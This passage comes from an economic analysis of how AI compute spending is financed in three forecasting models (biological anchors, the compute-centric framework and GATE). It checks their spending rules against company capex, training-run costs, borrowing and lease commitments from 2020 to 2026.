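The two spending inputs have a much larger effect than the others, and the Institute also identifies the doubling time of spending as the largest single cause of the difference. Two of the five changes push the other way. The superforecasters expected faster progress in algorithms than Cotra did, although their question covered only image recognition, where she also expects quicker gains. Their starting price for computation was lower than her 2020 figure but higher than her 2022 revision. The Institute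 kept the rest of her model, including the cap of 1% of GDP, the 3% growth rate and, most importantly, her estimates of how much computation transformative AI needs.

| Inputs | Chance that developers can afford the computation by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess (2020) | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
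| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

The aggressive and conservative rows are the two ends of a 90% confidence interval around the median forecasts. Even at the aggressive end, spending starts at $70 million and doubles only every 6.7 years, so the largest run would first cost $1 billion around 2050, 25 years later than in Cotra's path. The experts' individual forecasts were about ten times closer to Cotra's. The experts' median inputs still gave results similar to the superforecasters', but their most aggressive inputs gave a 51% chance by 2050, slightly above Cotra's 46%.

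The superforecasters' own forecasts of transformative AI differ from all of these rows. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability was 3.75% by 2070, with a definition based on world output growing by more than 15% in a year. Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35%. The gap suggests that most of them wouldn't accept the model, or its estimates of the computation needed.

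That disagreement also makes the 2090 date hard to interpret. Cotra's spending path depends on companies seeing a real chance of training a transformative model, so the superforecasters' low spending estimates probably reflect, in part, their doubts about transformative AI. The Institute's exercise combines those estimates with a model in which transformative AI arrives once somebody buys enough computation. If AI kept improving as Cotra expects, the superforecasters would presumably raise their spending estimates.

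The result also depends on Cotra's high estimates of training requirements. The Institute notes that if transformative AI needs far less computation than her central estimates, even the superforecasters' inputs are consistent with very short timelines.

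## Who supplies the money in each model, and on what terms?

In biological anchors, the money comes from a company or government that never has to recover it. In the compute-centric framework, it comes from whoever has recognized AI's value, and there is always enough to buy all the chips factories can make. In GATE, it comes from the savings of every household in the world, and households get it back later as higher consumption. None of the models includes a borrower who might default, so each spending rule assumes that finance works better than it usually does.

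### Biological anchors has no term for repayment

Cotra's rule needs a buyer who can afford the largest run and will pay about 32% more for the next year's. She checked what companies could afford by looking at their cash and how much they might borrow. But in her formula, a run's earnings have no effect on the next budget. Near the cap of 1% of GDP, the buyer would more likely be a government, which doesn't need the run to make a profit. The funding terms would then be much easier, but the formula would stay the same.

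In an online discussion of her draft, Cotra suggested a way to fill this gap. A forecaster could estimate the total gain to the world from a transformative model and the share of it that the developer could keep as profit. The forecaster would also need to estimate the size of the leading firm over time, which could follow either the world economy or the profits from smaller models. These estimates would give the most that a rational firm should invest.

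Cotra's rule doesn't calculate how much spending the expected returns would justify, but a rough estimate is possible. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes transformative AI in Cotra's sense as AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster. If world output of $110 trillion started growing at 30% a year instead of 3%, the extra output of the first five years would be worth about $480 trillion today at a 10% discount rate. A developer that expected to keep 1% of it, and thought its training run had a 10% chance of working, could justify spending $480 billion, or twice Cotra's cap for 2025. If it expected to keep only 0.1%, it could justify $48 billion.

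Nobody knows either of those percentages to within a factor of ten, so the surplus method gives a reason for a spending limit but not a reliable estimate of its size. The discount rate matters less, because the extra output is still worth about $200 trillion at 40%, which is closer to the rate GATE's household would require in such a boom.

In the same discussion, a reader suggested that some funding might be "irrational". For example, part of the value that Microsoft captured has gone to global development because one of its owners chose to spend his fortune that way, and someone might fund transformative AI in the same spirit. Cotra thought companies would more likely spend less than the rational amount, since the profits could be unprecedented and companies might be unable to raise enough capital. Only the 2.5-year doubling time in her rule could reflect this limit on financing, and she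 didn't derive it from what lenders or shareholders would accept.

### The compute-centric framework assumes willing funders

Davidson expects that after wake-up, the world's supply of computation will be limited by how fast people can design and make chips, not by willingness to pay. For this to hold, somebody must spend years offering chipmakers as much money as they can use, even if AI revenue lags behind.

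The higher chip prices that the Compute-Centric Framework ignores matter more for finance than for computation, because developers would have to raise more cash to train the same models. The extra money would go to chipmakers and their suppliers, who might spend some of it on new factories, but the developers' investors would have to put it up first.

In 2023 a reader asked Davidson how falling prices and unemployment would affect the incentive to profit from automation. He replied that leaving out profit incentives was a "significant weakness" of his report. In the same reply, he said that spending might be limited to about $5 billion a run if AI firms captured too little of the value they create.

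One of his other answers shows how that could happen. If AI multiplied the supply of therapy a hundredfold, he wrote, the price would fall and the value of the industry would rise by much less than a hundredfold. Most of the benefit would go to patients rather than become revenue that an AI company could use to repay its investors.

A $5 billion limit would change Davidson's forecast a lot. If wake-up comes in 2030 with a $4 billion run, the largest run reaches the limit in under three months. After that, effective compute grows only through better chips and algorithms. At Cotra's rates of improvement for both, a 10,000-fold gap takes about 16 years to cross, compared with 9 years if the run's share of world spending can rise tenfold. AI that does research would shorten both times. The limit would matter less if governments also woke up.

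Davidson also mentioned that Epoch AI was working on a model in which investment would maximise future profits. GATE appeared two years later and still leaves out AI firms' profits, because its planner serves households.

### GATE has savers but no lenders

Apart from the yearly budget, the only financial limit on the planner in *GATE* is that investment can't be negative, so it can stop replacing old buildings and machines but can't turn them back into money for chips. The model has no lenders, so it has no borrowing limits or defaults. Epoch AI chose this set-up to avoid possibly arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets will work.

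A competitive market could come close to the planner's choice of spending on chips that run AI systems, because owners would rent them out for roughly what the last chip adds to output, which is also how the planner values them. Training is harder to finance privately, because once a model exists, competition pushes its price down towards the cost of running it, leaving little to repay the cost of training. This doesn't affect the planner's choice, since households benefit from the model whatever they pay for it. Private investors would finance as much training as the planner does only if developers had enough market power to charge well above running costs, or if a government covered the difference.

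Market power could also change the path in ways that GATE can't represent. *GATE* gives the example of a concentrated market, in which AI firms might hold back new capabilities or release them sooner.

### Can revenue keep up?

One way to test a spending path is to assume the developer pays for it from its own revenue. If the largest run always takes the same share of revenue, revenue has to grow as fast as the cost of the run.

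| Path | Revenue growth needed per year | How long it must last |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, below the cap | 32% | About 22 years |
| Biological anchors, at the cap | 3% | Until 2100 |
| Compute-centric framework, run's share of world spending rising | 164% | About 3 years with tenfold room, 6 with hundredfold room |
| Compute-centric framework, share at its limit | 25% | Until spending reaches its ceiling |

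Cotra's 32% annual growth rate is modest for a young company, but few companies sustain it for two decades. If the largest run takes 10% of revenue, a $1 billion run in 2025 needs a developer with $10 billion in revenue, and the $460 billion run of 2047 needs one with $4.6 trillion, or 10% of US GDP. That 10% share of revenue may be too high, because Cotra expects a whole project to cost 2 to 10 times as much as its final run. The project would then take 20% to 100% of the developer's revenue.

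Davidson's path requires much faster growth over a much shorter period. If revenue grows more slowly than 164% a year, the training run uses a rising share of it. The next table starts from a share of 10% at wake-up.

| Revenue growth per year | Share of revenue after 3 years | Share after 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 164% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% | 23% | 53% |
| 50% | 54% | 296% |
| 25% | 94% | 883% |

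A developer whose revenue doubles every year could barely fund three years of Davidson's fast phase without outside money. If the phase lasted six years, the largest run would take more than half of revenue, before counting staff, experiments and the cost of serving customers. If revenue grew 50% a year, outside investors would have to pay for most of the programme even in a three-year phase. So Davidson's rule depends most on outside finance when the largest run has the most room to grow.

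### What investors would need to earn

Suppose instead that investors pay $100 billion for chips that last five years, and want a return of 10% a year. A dollar paid at the end of each of those years is worth 0.91 + 0.83 + 0.75 + 0.68 + 0.62 = $3.79 today. The chips therefore have to bring in 100 / 3.79, or about $26 billion a year, in net income, meaning revenue minus running costs such as electricity and staff. An accountant would also subtract $20 billion a year for the ageing of the chips and report a profit of about $6 billion.

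| Return investors want | Chips last 5 years | Chips last 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $26bn a year | $40bn a year |
| 15% | $30bn a year | $44bn a year |
| 20% | $33bn a year | $47bn a year |

Doubling the required return adds about $7 billion a year to what the chips must bring in, while shortening their useful life by two years adds about $14 billion. Investors in AI chips thus have more reason to worry about how soon the chips go out of date than about interest rates. The chance of failure matters even more. If investors think there is a 50% chance that the chips earn nothing, the chips must bring in about $53 billion a year if they succeed.

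By this test, Cotra's $100 billion final run in 2040 has to earn $26 billion a year for five years, and a project costing ten times as much has to earn about $264 billion a year. The resulting model may not keep its lead for five years. If rivals catch up after two, the run has to earn about $58 billion in each of those two years.

Davidson's ceiling on world spending, $10 trillion a year, passes the test. Buyers who spent that much every year would owe payments on five years of purchases at a time, about $13 trillion a year in total. That is a quarter of the world's current wages, and paying it is at least possible if AI does a large part of the world's work.

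GATE's first year is harder to finance. An investment of $25 trillion would need $6.6 trillion a year in net income, or 6% of world output, at a time when AI can do no more tasks than it can today. Lenders would also have little collateral, because adjustment costs mean that each dollar spent on compute buys less than five cents' worth of chips.

Payments also start after the purchase, so a buyer whose purchases are growing quickly owes money mostly on the much smaller purchases of earlier years. At a 10% return and a five-year life, the net income that a buyer needs each year depends on how fast its purchases grow:

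| Growth in yearly chip purchases | Net income needed, as a share of that year's purchases |
|---|---|
| 0% | 132% |
| 3% (Cotra at the cap) | 121% |
| 25% (Davidson, share at its limit) | 71% |
| 32% (Cotra below the cap) | 62% |
| 164% (Davidson, share rising) | 16% |

### When the source of money doesn't matter

A respectable argument for leaving finance out of a forecast rests on a 1958 result by the economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller. They showed that when capital markets work perfectly, a company's value doesn't depend on how it raises its money.

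If a data centre costs $100 billion today and has equal chances of being worth $150 billion or $90 billion in a year, its average value in a year is $120 billion. If investors want a 10% return for this kind of risk, the data centre is worth $109 billion today, so the owners gain $9 billion by building it with their own money.

Now suppose the owners borrow half the cost at 5%. They will owe $52.5 billion, which they can pay even in the bad case, and will keep $97.5 billion or $37.5 billion, on average $67.5 billion. The loan is worth $50 billion, so the owners' share must be worth the other $59 billion of the data centre's value. They put in $50 billion, so they again gain $9 billion. Borrowing makes the owners' investment riskier, so they now need to earn 14% on it, and the average cost of the money is still 10%.

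The company's own cash is no cheaper than outside funding, since the owners could have taken it as dividends and invested it elsewhere at the same risk. So if capital markets worked perfectly, a start-up with no revenue could pay for the same training runs as a highly profitable giant, and a forecaster would only have to know whether the run is worth more than it costs. This supports Cotra and Davidson's decision not to model loans and share sales, but not their omission of what a run is expected to earn, since even in a perfect market investors wouldn't fund a project that loses money on average.

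### Why it may matter for AI

The argument can hold when payoffs are uncertain, as the data centre shows, but it fails when people disagree about the odds. Suppose a $100 billion run would bring in $1 trillion if it worked. Managers who think it has a 20% chance expect $200 billion on average, while outsiders who think it has a 5% chance expect $50 billion. A company with $100 billion of its own will go ahead, but one that needs the outsiders' money won't be able to. Such disagreements are likely in AI, since the superforecasters' projected spending for 2050 was less than a thousandth of Cotra's.

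Bankruptcy also costs money in itself, because the company loses staff, pays lawyers and sells its chips in a hurry. If the owners had borrowed nearly the whole cost of the data centre, they couldn't repay in the bad case. Suppose the bankruptcy then destroyed $20 billion. At a 50% chance, the average loss would be $10 billion, which is worth $9 billion today and wipes out the entire gain. The project would therefore be worth building only if the company could fund it without depending on loans.

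Private information makes outside money more expensive too. A developer knows more about its next model than its investors do, so they may suspect that it sells new shares when its managers think the price is too high. The developer could show investors its research results, but results that convince them could also help rivals.

Spillovers work differently, because they lower what the run is worth to its developer and leave the logic about loans and shares untouched.

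These problems should matter little for a $1 billion training run by a large, profitable company, but a lot for runs of $100 billion or more, which few companies could pay for from their own cash.

### Companies that have to break even

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, starts from a warning that the five largest American technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending on AI infrastructure. It then works backwards from that spending to the profits that would justify it.

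In this model, firms can raise any amount of money from investors who want 15% a year, and AI capital loses 25% of its value annually. A firm keeps buying capital until the last dollar earns 40 cents a year, just enough to cover both. If AI becomes more productive, that dollar earns more, so firms buy more capital until the return falls back to 40 cents. The amount of capital they want grows by the same factor as productivity.

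In 2022, before the boom, the five firms invested $155 billion. Wachter and Wachter assume that this just replaced worn-out capital, which implies a stock of 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion. They put the firms' actual and projected investment for 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion. Part of this enlarges the stock and the rest replaces what wears out, so the jump in productivity that makes it all break even is

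(2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

The stock then rises to about $1.7 trillion. At 40 cents per dollar of stock, it has to earn about $670 billion a year before depreciation, up from about $250 billion before the boom.

The 15% required return doesn't affect the factor of 2.7 because it applies both before and after the jump. If it had fallen from 15% to 10%, for instance, cheaper money would explain part of the spending, and a jump of about 2.2 would be enough. Wachter and Wachter think the required return rose, if anything, which would require a bigger jump. They also repeat the calculation for each firm and get factors from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so some firms are expecting far more growth than others.

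This method shows what managers must believe if they are investing sensibly, but those beliefs may be wrong. If customers won't pay for more AI, Wachter and Wachter expect falling share prices, missed interest payments and perhaps bankruptcy. Firms may also overinvest in a race where the winner takes most of the market, because each plans for a share that they can't all have. Cautious managers, or firms protecting a monopoly, may invest less than the technology justifies.

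Bankruptcy comes up in the warning and in this discussion, but the model assumes that finance adjusts without friction. Its equations tie spending to expected profits through a break-even condition. A borrowing limit would be stricter, since it can stop a firm from making an investment that would have been profitable.

Even so, the break-even condition allows something that Cotra's and Davidson's rules don't, which is a fall in spending. Wachter and Wachter suppose that in 2028 firms see a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of the next two years. That chance alone raises the capital they want from $1.7 trillion to almost $3 trillion. If neither jump comes, they want only about $1.8 trillion in 2030. Firms that bought nothing at all that year would still have $2.2 trillion. The model gives this outcome a probability of 25%, and yearly investment then settles at $441 billion,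 less than half of the $1.09 trillion projected for 2027. (In a more realistic version, firms close only a third of the gap each year, so the fall is gentler.)

Uncertainty raises investment in Wachter and Wachter's model but lowers the planner's first-year spending in GATE, because the two models start from different expectations. GATE's planner is sure of full automation by default, so uncertainty adds a chance that it won't happen. The firms in Wachter and Wachter's model expect no further progress until 2028, so uncertainty adds a chance that progress will be better than they expect.

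### Adding a finance limit to the rules

A forecaster could add a simple limit to any of the three spending paths:

investment in chips = min [ amount from the spending rule , M × N ]

N is the yearly net income that investors feel sure of and that isn't committed to earlier purchases. M is how many dollars of chips each dollar of that income can pay for. It is 3.8 if the chips last five years and investors want a 10% return, and 2.3 if the chips last three years and investors want 15%.

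How fast N can grow depends largely on who supplies the money. Shareholders may accept income expected in ten years, so a good demonstration could raise N suddenly, much as wake-up does in Davidson's framework. Lenders look at existing income or income that customers have promised in contracts. If lenders supply most of the money, N grows only as fast as revenue, and Davidson's growth of 164% a year becomes very hard to reach. Cotra's path would meet this limit less often at first because it grows slowly, though a $100 billion run would still need about $26 billion a year in dependable income. GATE's planner would meet the limit in the first year.

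The cost of funding affects AI spending less than the amount of funding available. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the boom raises the return on safe assets by about half a percentage point and the extra return shareholders want for risk by about three points. Raising the required return from 10% to 13.5% increases the yearly payment on $100 billion of five-year chips only from $26 billion to $29 billion.

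The limit would matter most soon after rapid growth ends. Suppose a buyer's chip purchases have been growing at 164% a year, reach $100 billion, and then grow at 25% a year, as they might once the largest training run can't take a bigger share of the world's chips. Payments to investors are about $16 billion in the year of the slowdown. Five years later, purchases have tripled to $305 billion, but payments have risen more than thirteenfold, to about $216 billion. A company could therefore appear able to pay throughout Davidson's fast phase and struggle to pay several years later, even if AI kept improving and the company's spending never fell.

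## Which rule comes closest to what has been spent since 2020?

Davidson's rule comes closest to the shape of actual spending. The capex of the largest technology firms was flat in 2022 and 2023 and then grew faster each year, much as spending does after wake-up in his framework. But capex took off well before AI could, by his estimates, do 6% of cognitive tasks, and purchases of AI chips have since grown at more than twice his central rate. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for the largest training run in 2025 was probably right to within a factor of two or three, though budgets have since grown much faster than her rule allows. GATE's planner invests at least fifty times as much in 2025 as the world did.

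### The capex record

Most counts of AI spending start with a few American companies, which do most of the building and publish accounts. *Financing the AI Buildout*, a Brookings Institution paper by Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), adds up the capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The table uses its totals for 2020 and 2026 and Wachter and Wachter's totals for the other years. The last column assumes GWP of $110 trillion in 2025, growing at 3% a year.

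| Year | Capex of the five firms | Share of US GDP | Share of GWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97bn | 0.5% | 0.10% |
| 2022 | $155bn | 0.6% | 0.15% |
| 2023 | $150bn | 0.5% | 0.14% |
| 2024 | $226bn | 0.8% | 0.21% |
| 2025 | $381bn | 1.2% | 0.35% |
| 2026 (forecast) | about $800bn | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090bn | 3.4% | 0.9% |

The firms spend some of this money outside the United States, so the shares of US GDP are approximate. For comparison, Wachter and Wachter put the peak of the telecommunications boom in the late 1990s at about 1.5% of US GDP.

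Published totals differ mainly because they cover different firms. After first-quarter results, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans, and Microsoft trimmed its plan. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of these firms' spending, put the total at $720 billion to $740 billion in October. Adding Oracle's forecast of $65 billion gives about $800 billion, in line with Van Nieuwerburgh's figure.

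The Greek financial news article *Moody's* (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, 2026) gives the same $800 billion from the credit-rating agency Moody's, whose count also includes CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. All these counts leave out SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI and plans to invest $88 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that global AI capex is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of GWP.

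Some of the firms' capex has little to do with AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon spent $51 billion of its $79 billion capex on its cloud division and the rest on things such as warehouses. Sources also count capex differently. For the four firms that quarter, Fitzgerald counts over $210 billion and Finance.ua counts $207 billion. The difference seems to come from Amazon's finance leases, which work much like loans for buying equipment.

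Growth rates depend on the same choices. Wachter and Wachter get 98% for 2026, compared with 77% for the four firms. Part of the gap probably comes from Microsoft, because their 2025 figure for it covers the financial year that ended in June 2025 and so misses much of the increase in calendar 2025. Oracle, whose capex triples in their forecast, accounts for some of the rest. Growth hasn't slowed yet on either count, since Fitzgerald's third-quarter total is 84% higher than a year earlier.

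### Did any training run cost $1 billion by 2025?

Released models cost less to train than the $20 million that Cotra expected for 2020 and the $80 million she expected for 2021. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost about $4.6 million, and Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 cost about $50 million in 2022. Her early figures could still have been roughly right, since she allowed for unreleased models that cost more.

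The evidence for 2025 is indirect. One approach is to extend the trend. According to Epoch AI, the computation in the largest language-model runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, while chips have become about 30% more cost-effective a year, so the cost has grown by a factor of 3.1 to 3.8 a year. Starting from GPT-4's $50 million, three years of that growth gives $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion. This estimate is probably too high. Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025, and it judged that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, released that February.

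Company budgets give another estimate. According to press reports used by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025, and Anthropic spent just over 40% as much. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that at least $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $2.3 billion compute bill in the first half of 2025 went to training, research and its own use of its models. If OpenAI divided its bill in the same way, it spent about $8 billion on such work, and a $1 billion training run would have taken an eighth of that.

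By Cotra's ratio, a project costs 2 to 10 times as much as its final run, so if the $8 billion had all gone to one project, the run would have cost $0.8 billion to $4 billion. But OpenAI developed several models that year, so its largest run probably cost near the bottom of that range or less. A cost between $300 million, Cotra's conservative figure, and a little over $1 billion fits all of this evidence. OpenAI could clearly have afforded a $1 billion run, and Cotra had argued most carefully for that part of the forecast.

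### One run and the whole budget

The cost of the largest training run has become a poor guide to what AI companies spend. OpenAI's data-centre capacity tripled in 2025, even though its new flagship model that year took less computation to train than the previous one. The extra computers went to experiments, other kinds of training and serving customers.

According to Anthropic's filing, its compute bill rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the share spent on serving customers fell from at most 44% to at most 27%. Training, research and internal use took at least $5.9 billion, about five times as much as a year earlier. That sum includes experiments and employees' use of Claude, Anthropic's model, so the largest training run must have cost much less.

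Cotra's rule raises the cost of the largest run by 32% between 2025 and 2026, to about $1.3 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computation in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If OpenAI's largest run kept the same share of the budget, a $1 billion run in 2025 would be followed by a $3 billion run in 2026, a cost that Cotra's rule doesn't reach until 2029. A forecaster who keeps Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years therefore has to expect the largest run's share of spending on computation to keep shrinking.

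Biological Anchors caps spending on one training run at 1% of US GDP, a figure based on government megaprojects. Five companies are now spending about 2.5% of GDP without a national project to pay for it. Van Nieuwerburgh projects an average of 3.6% a year from 2025 to 2032, which he calculates would be a larger share of the economy than the American canal, railway, electrification or highway booms took. The money buys computation for many models and millions of customers, so it doesn't follow that one run will reach 1%. But the spending does weaken the idea that only a government could raise such sums.

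### The tournament's low forecasts

The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did much worse than Cotra. They forecast $35 million for 2024, but GPT-4 had already cost more than that in 2022, the year of the tournament.

Their doubling time of 8.4 years has been no more accurate. It implies that the largest run in 2026 would cost about $41 million, but Anthropic spent an average of $49 million a day on compute in the first half of that year. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, when few people expected AI companies to earn billions in revenue. But Cotra came much closer two years earlier by asking what a company would pay if AI kept improving.

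### Has wake-up happened?

A $1 billion training run in 2025 probably falls short of Davidson's criterion, which is AI able to do 6% of cognitive tasks. His best guesses imply that training such AI takes about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP of effective compute. At Cotra's revised price, $1 billion buys about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025. Progress in algorithms since 2020, at about 30% a year, makes that worth nearly five times as much, or 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is still about 250 times too little.

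Economic evidence supports the same conclusion, but more weakly, because companies may not yet use all that AI can do. Davidson values 6% of cognitive tasks at $3 trillion. Anthropic's annualised revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $46 billion, or 1.5% of that. Moody's doesn't expect AI to raise productivity much across the economy in the coming year. Wachter and Wachter attribute about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in US output in late 2025 to AI investment, but that fifth came from building data centres, not from AI doing people's work.

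Investors, however, have behaved as though wake-up had already come. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. Total capex was flat that year, probably because the big firms first moved money from other equipment to AI chips. It then grew by 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025. Davidson expected world spending on suitable chips to grow about fivefold between 2022 and 2030. The five firms' capex, a broader measure, has grown fivefold in four years.

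So spending sped up first. Investors may need much less than 6% to be convinced. Davidson thought impressive demonstrations might be enough, and ChatGPT was one. Alternatively, AI may have reached 6% with far less computation than he assumed. Nobody measures how many tasks AI could automate, so we can't tell which explanation is right, but both imply that a forecaster should set the trigger earlier.

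Davidson's path for the largest run fits well if the trigger comes earlier. If wake-up came at the start of 2023, when the largest run cost about $50 million, continuously compounded growth of 97% a year would take the cost to about $350 million at the start of 2025 and $920 million at the start of 2026, almost the same range as the estimates above. The match is less impressive than it looks because the date was chosen after seeing what happened.

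### Chips grew faster than Davidson thought possible

Capex growth of 77% a year is about 57% in continuous terms. That is far above Davidson's 22% for world spending on FLOP, and above the 40% that would have surprised him. The comparison isn't exact, because his figures leave out price rises.

Epoch AI reports that renting an AI chip for an hour cost about 30% more by May 2026 than at the start of the year. If buyers had also paid 30% more for every chip and building, spending 77% more would have bought only 36% more chips and buildings. That is a continuous growth rate of 31%, which is within Davidson's range. But rental prices can rise faster than the price of new chips, so this correction is too large.

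Epoch AI provides a better measure for 2025. It estimates that 2.7 times as much computing power was installed that year as in 2024. Dividing by 1.3, to account for the 30% yearly gain in chips' value for money, gives spending growth by a factor of about 2.1, or 73% in continuous terms, excluding price rises. Davidson's estimate was therefore far too low, at least for that year.

In dollars, the industry is already ahead of where Davidson's path puts it in 2030. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data centre, and Alphabet reports a similar split. Two-thirds of the five firms' capex is about $250 billion in 2025 and $530 billion in 2026. Davidson's path, with a wake-up in 2030, has world spending on FLOP at about $150 billion in 2025 and $400 billion in 2030.

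His precedents probably explain the error, because they measured how fast a whole industry can expand. AI chips were a small part of the chip industry in 2022, so manufacturers could raise output quickly by switching factory space from other chips to AI chips. That source of growth runs out once AI chips fill the most advanced factories, and 22% may turn out to be a good estimate for the years after that.

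Davidson's other growth term is the share of the world's computation that goes to the largest run. Epoch AI has similar figures for whole companies. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Its computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's grew threefold. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% and keep growing at OpenAI's pace. They would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. After that, their growth would depend on how fast the world makes chips. Of the three models, only Davidson's has these two phases.

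### Chips, power and delays

Davidson expected supply to limit spending after wake-up, and there are signs that it does. Microsoft cut its capex plan for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity. Its finance chief said "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Anthropic says in its filing that its customers consistently want more computation than it can provide. Moody's expects shortages of chips and limits on electricity to make American data centres slower and more expensive to build than their owners planned.

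Complaints like these rarely separate processors from memory chips, so they are better evidence that supply is tight than of which part is tightest. Electricity is easier to track. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks that access to power and suitable sites now matters as much to AI's expansion as better models and chips. OpenAI's data centres still grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, and the company forecasts a total in the low double digits for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, the additional capacity would cost about $410 billion at Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $41 billion a gigawatt. Money and electricity are hard to treat as separate limits, because each new gigawatt of capacity needs both.

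### Compared with GATE

Investment has moved in the direction of GATE's path but far more slowly. It rose from roughly 0.4% of GWP in 2025 to nearly 0.9% in 2026, compared with 24% in the first year of GATE's default run. If it doubled every year, it would reach 24% around 2031. The gap is almost entirely in dollars spent rather than in equipment. The five firms bought roughly $250 billion of computing equipment in 2025, which is within the range of $43 billion to $470 billion that GATE's planner gets after adjustment costs.

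### Where the money came from

The largest firms could pay for their data centres out of their own income in 2025, but by late 2026 they no longer could. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish report on company accounts, compares the first nine months of each year for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. The bond figures come from 聯合新聞網's *晶片難估值／AI下階段勝負 比誰資金鏈撐更久* (2026) and also include Oracle.

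| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations, four firms, January to September | $402bn | $498bn |
| Capex, four firms, January to September | $257bn | $497bn |
| Share buybacks by Alphabet and Meta, January to September | over $66bn | none |
| Investment-grade bonds, five firms | $107bn (full year) | $218bn (to early October) |

When Cotra looked at how much money the technology companies held, she had in mind that they would pay from cash flow. That worked until about the middle of 2026. In the third quarter, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each spent more than they took in, and only Microsoft had cash left over.

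Borrowing fits her assumptions too. Moody's put the five firms' combined debt at about $770 billion in the middle of 2026. Alphabet alone was worth more than $3 trillion even after its shares fell almost 13% in one day in October, so the largest firms are well below the 10% to 50% of market value she thought a company might borrow. Goldman Sachs estimates that debt pays for about a third of these companies' capex in 2026, according to Zeng's *AI Debt Risks Mount*.

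Chipmakers, by contrast, pay for their expansion from their own profits, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study described in EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026). This finding favors Davidson's framework, in which chip production has to keep growing whatever happens to the companies that buy the chips.

Borrowing by smaller and less creditworthy companies has also grown. UA.News' *US Federal Reserve finds over $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet AI obligations* puts all debt issued for advanced computing at more than $680 billion by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Much of this debt relies on promises from the large firms. A developer that could not borrow on its own credit signs a company such as Meta to a long lease and borrows against the future rent. Private credit funds, which lend money from pension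 funds, insurers and other large investors, take part in many of these deals. Meta has raised $27 billion in this way with the investment firm Blue Owl, and an affiliate of Apollo, another investment firm, will buy chips and lease them to SpaceX for about $40 billion.

The large firm doesn't record such promises as debt, at least until the lease begins. By the Federal Reserve's count, reported in The Irish Times' *Will the US’s gigantic $3.8tn bet on AI backfire?* (2026), seven companies have signed more than $1 trillion of leases that haven't started. They also have more than $2 trillion of other commitments, including contracts to pay for capacity whether or not they use it and guarantees to cover losses if buildings or chips are worth less than expected. The European Central Bank's total is $4.5 trillion, according to Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt*, but it includes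 Anthropic. These totals add up payments over many years without discounting them, so they look larger than an equivalent loan would.

This kind of finance resembles what Davidson assumes, that someone will always be willing to pay. But the lenders may not have recognized AI's potential, because they need only believe that Meta or Microsoft will pay its rent. If one of these firms stopped signing leases, the developers that depend on it couldn't borrow, however good AI had become.

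Share sales are a closer match for wake-up, because the buyers are paying for profits that may be many years away. SpaceX raised $86 billion when it listed in June 2026, and Alphabet sold about $85 billion of shares the same month. *Meta eyes record $97.5B equity raise for AI* describes Meta's plan in November to raise up to $97.5 billion. Anthropic also listed in November, after Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) reported that the sale could raise as much as $100 billion. None of the three forecasters expected companies as rich as Alphabet and Meta to sell new shares to pay for computers, and Cotra's estimate of what a company could raise left such sales out.

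Suppliers have also begun to finance their customers. Nvidia and AMD are investing $4 billion in Meta after it agreed in February to buy about $110 billion of chips from them (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia, AMD To Invest $4 Billion In Meta*, 2026). Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Nvidia has promised to cover up to $105 billion of any loss in value of an Ohio data centre that SoftBank's energy company is developing and OpenAI will rent.

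These deals look a little like GATE, where one household owns both the buyer and the seller of every chip and no money leaves the system. This is harmless in GATE because the planner knows what the chips will earn. Real suppliers don't know this, and if demand falls short, they lose sales and the value of their investment at the same time.

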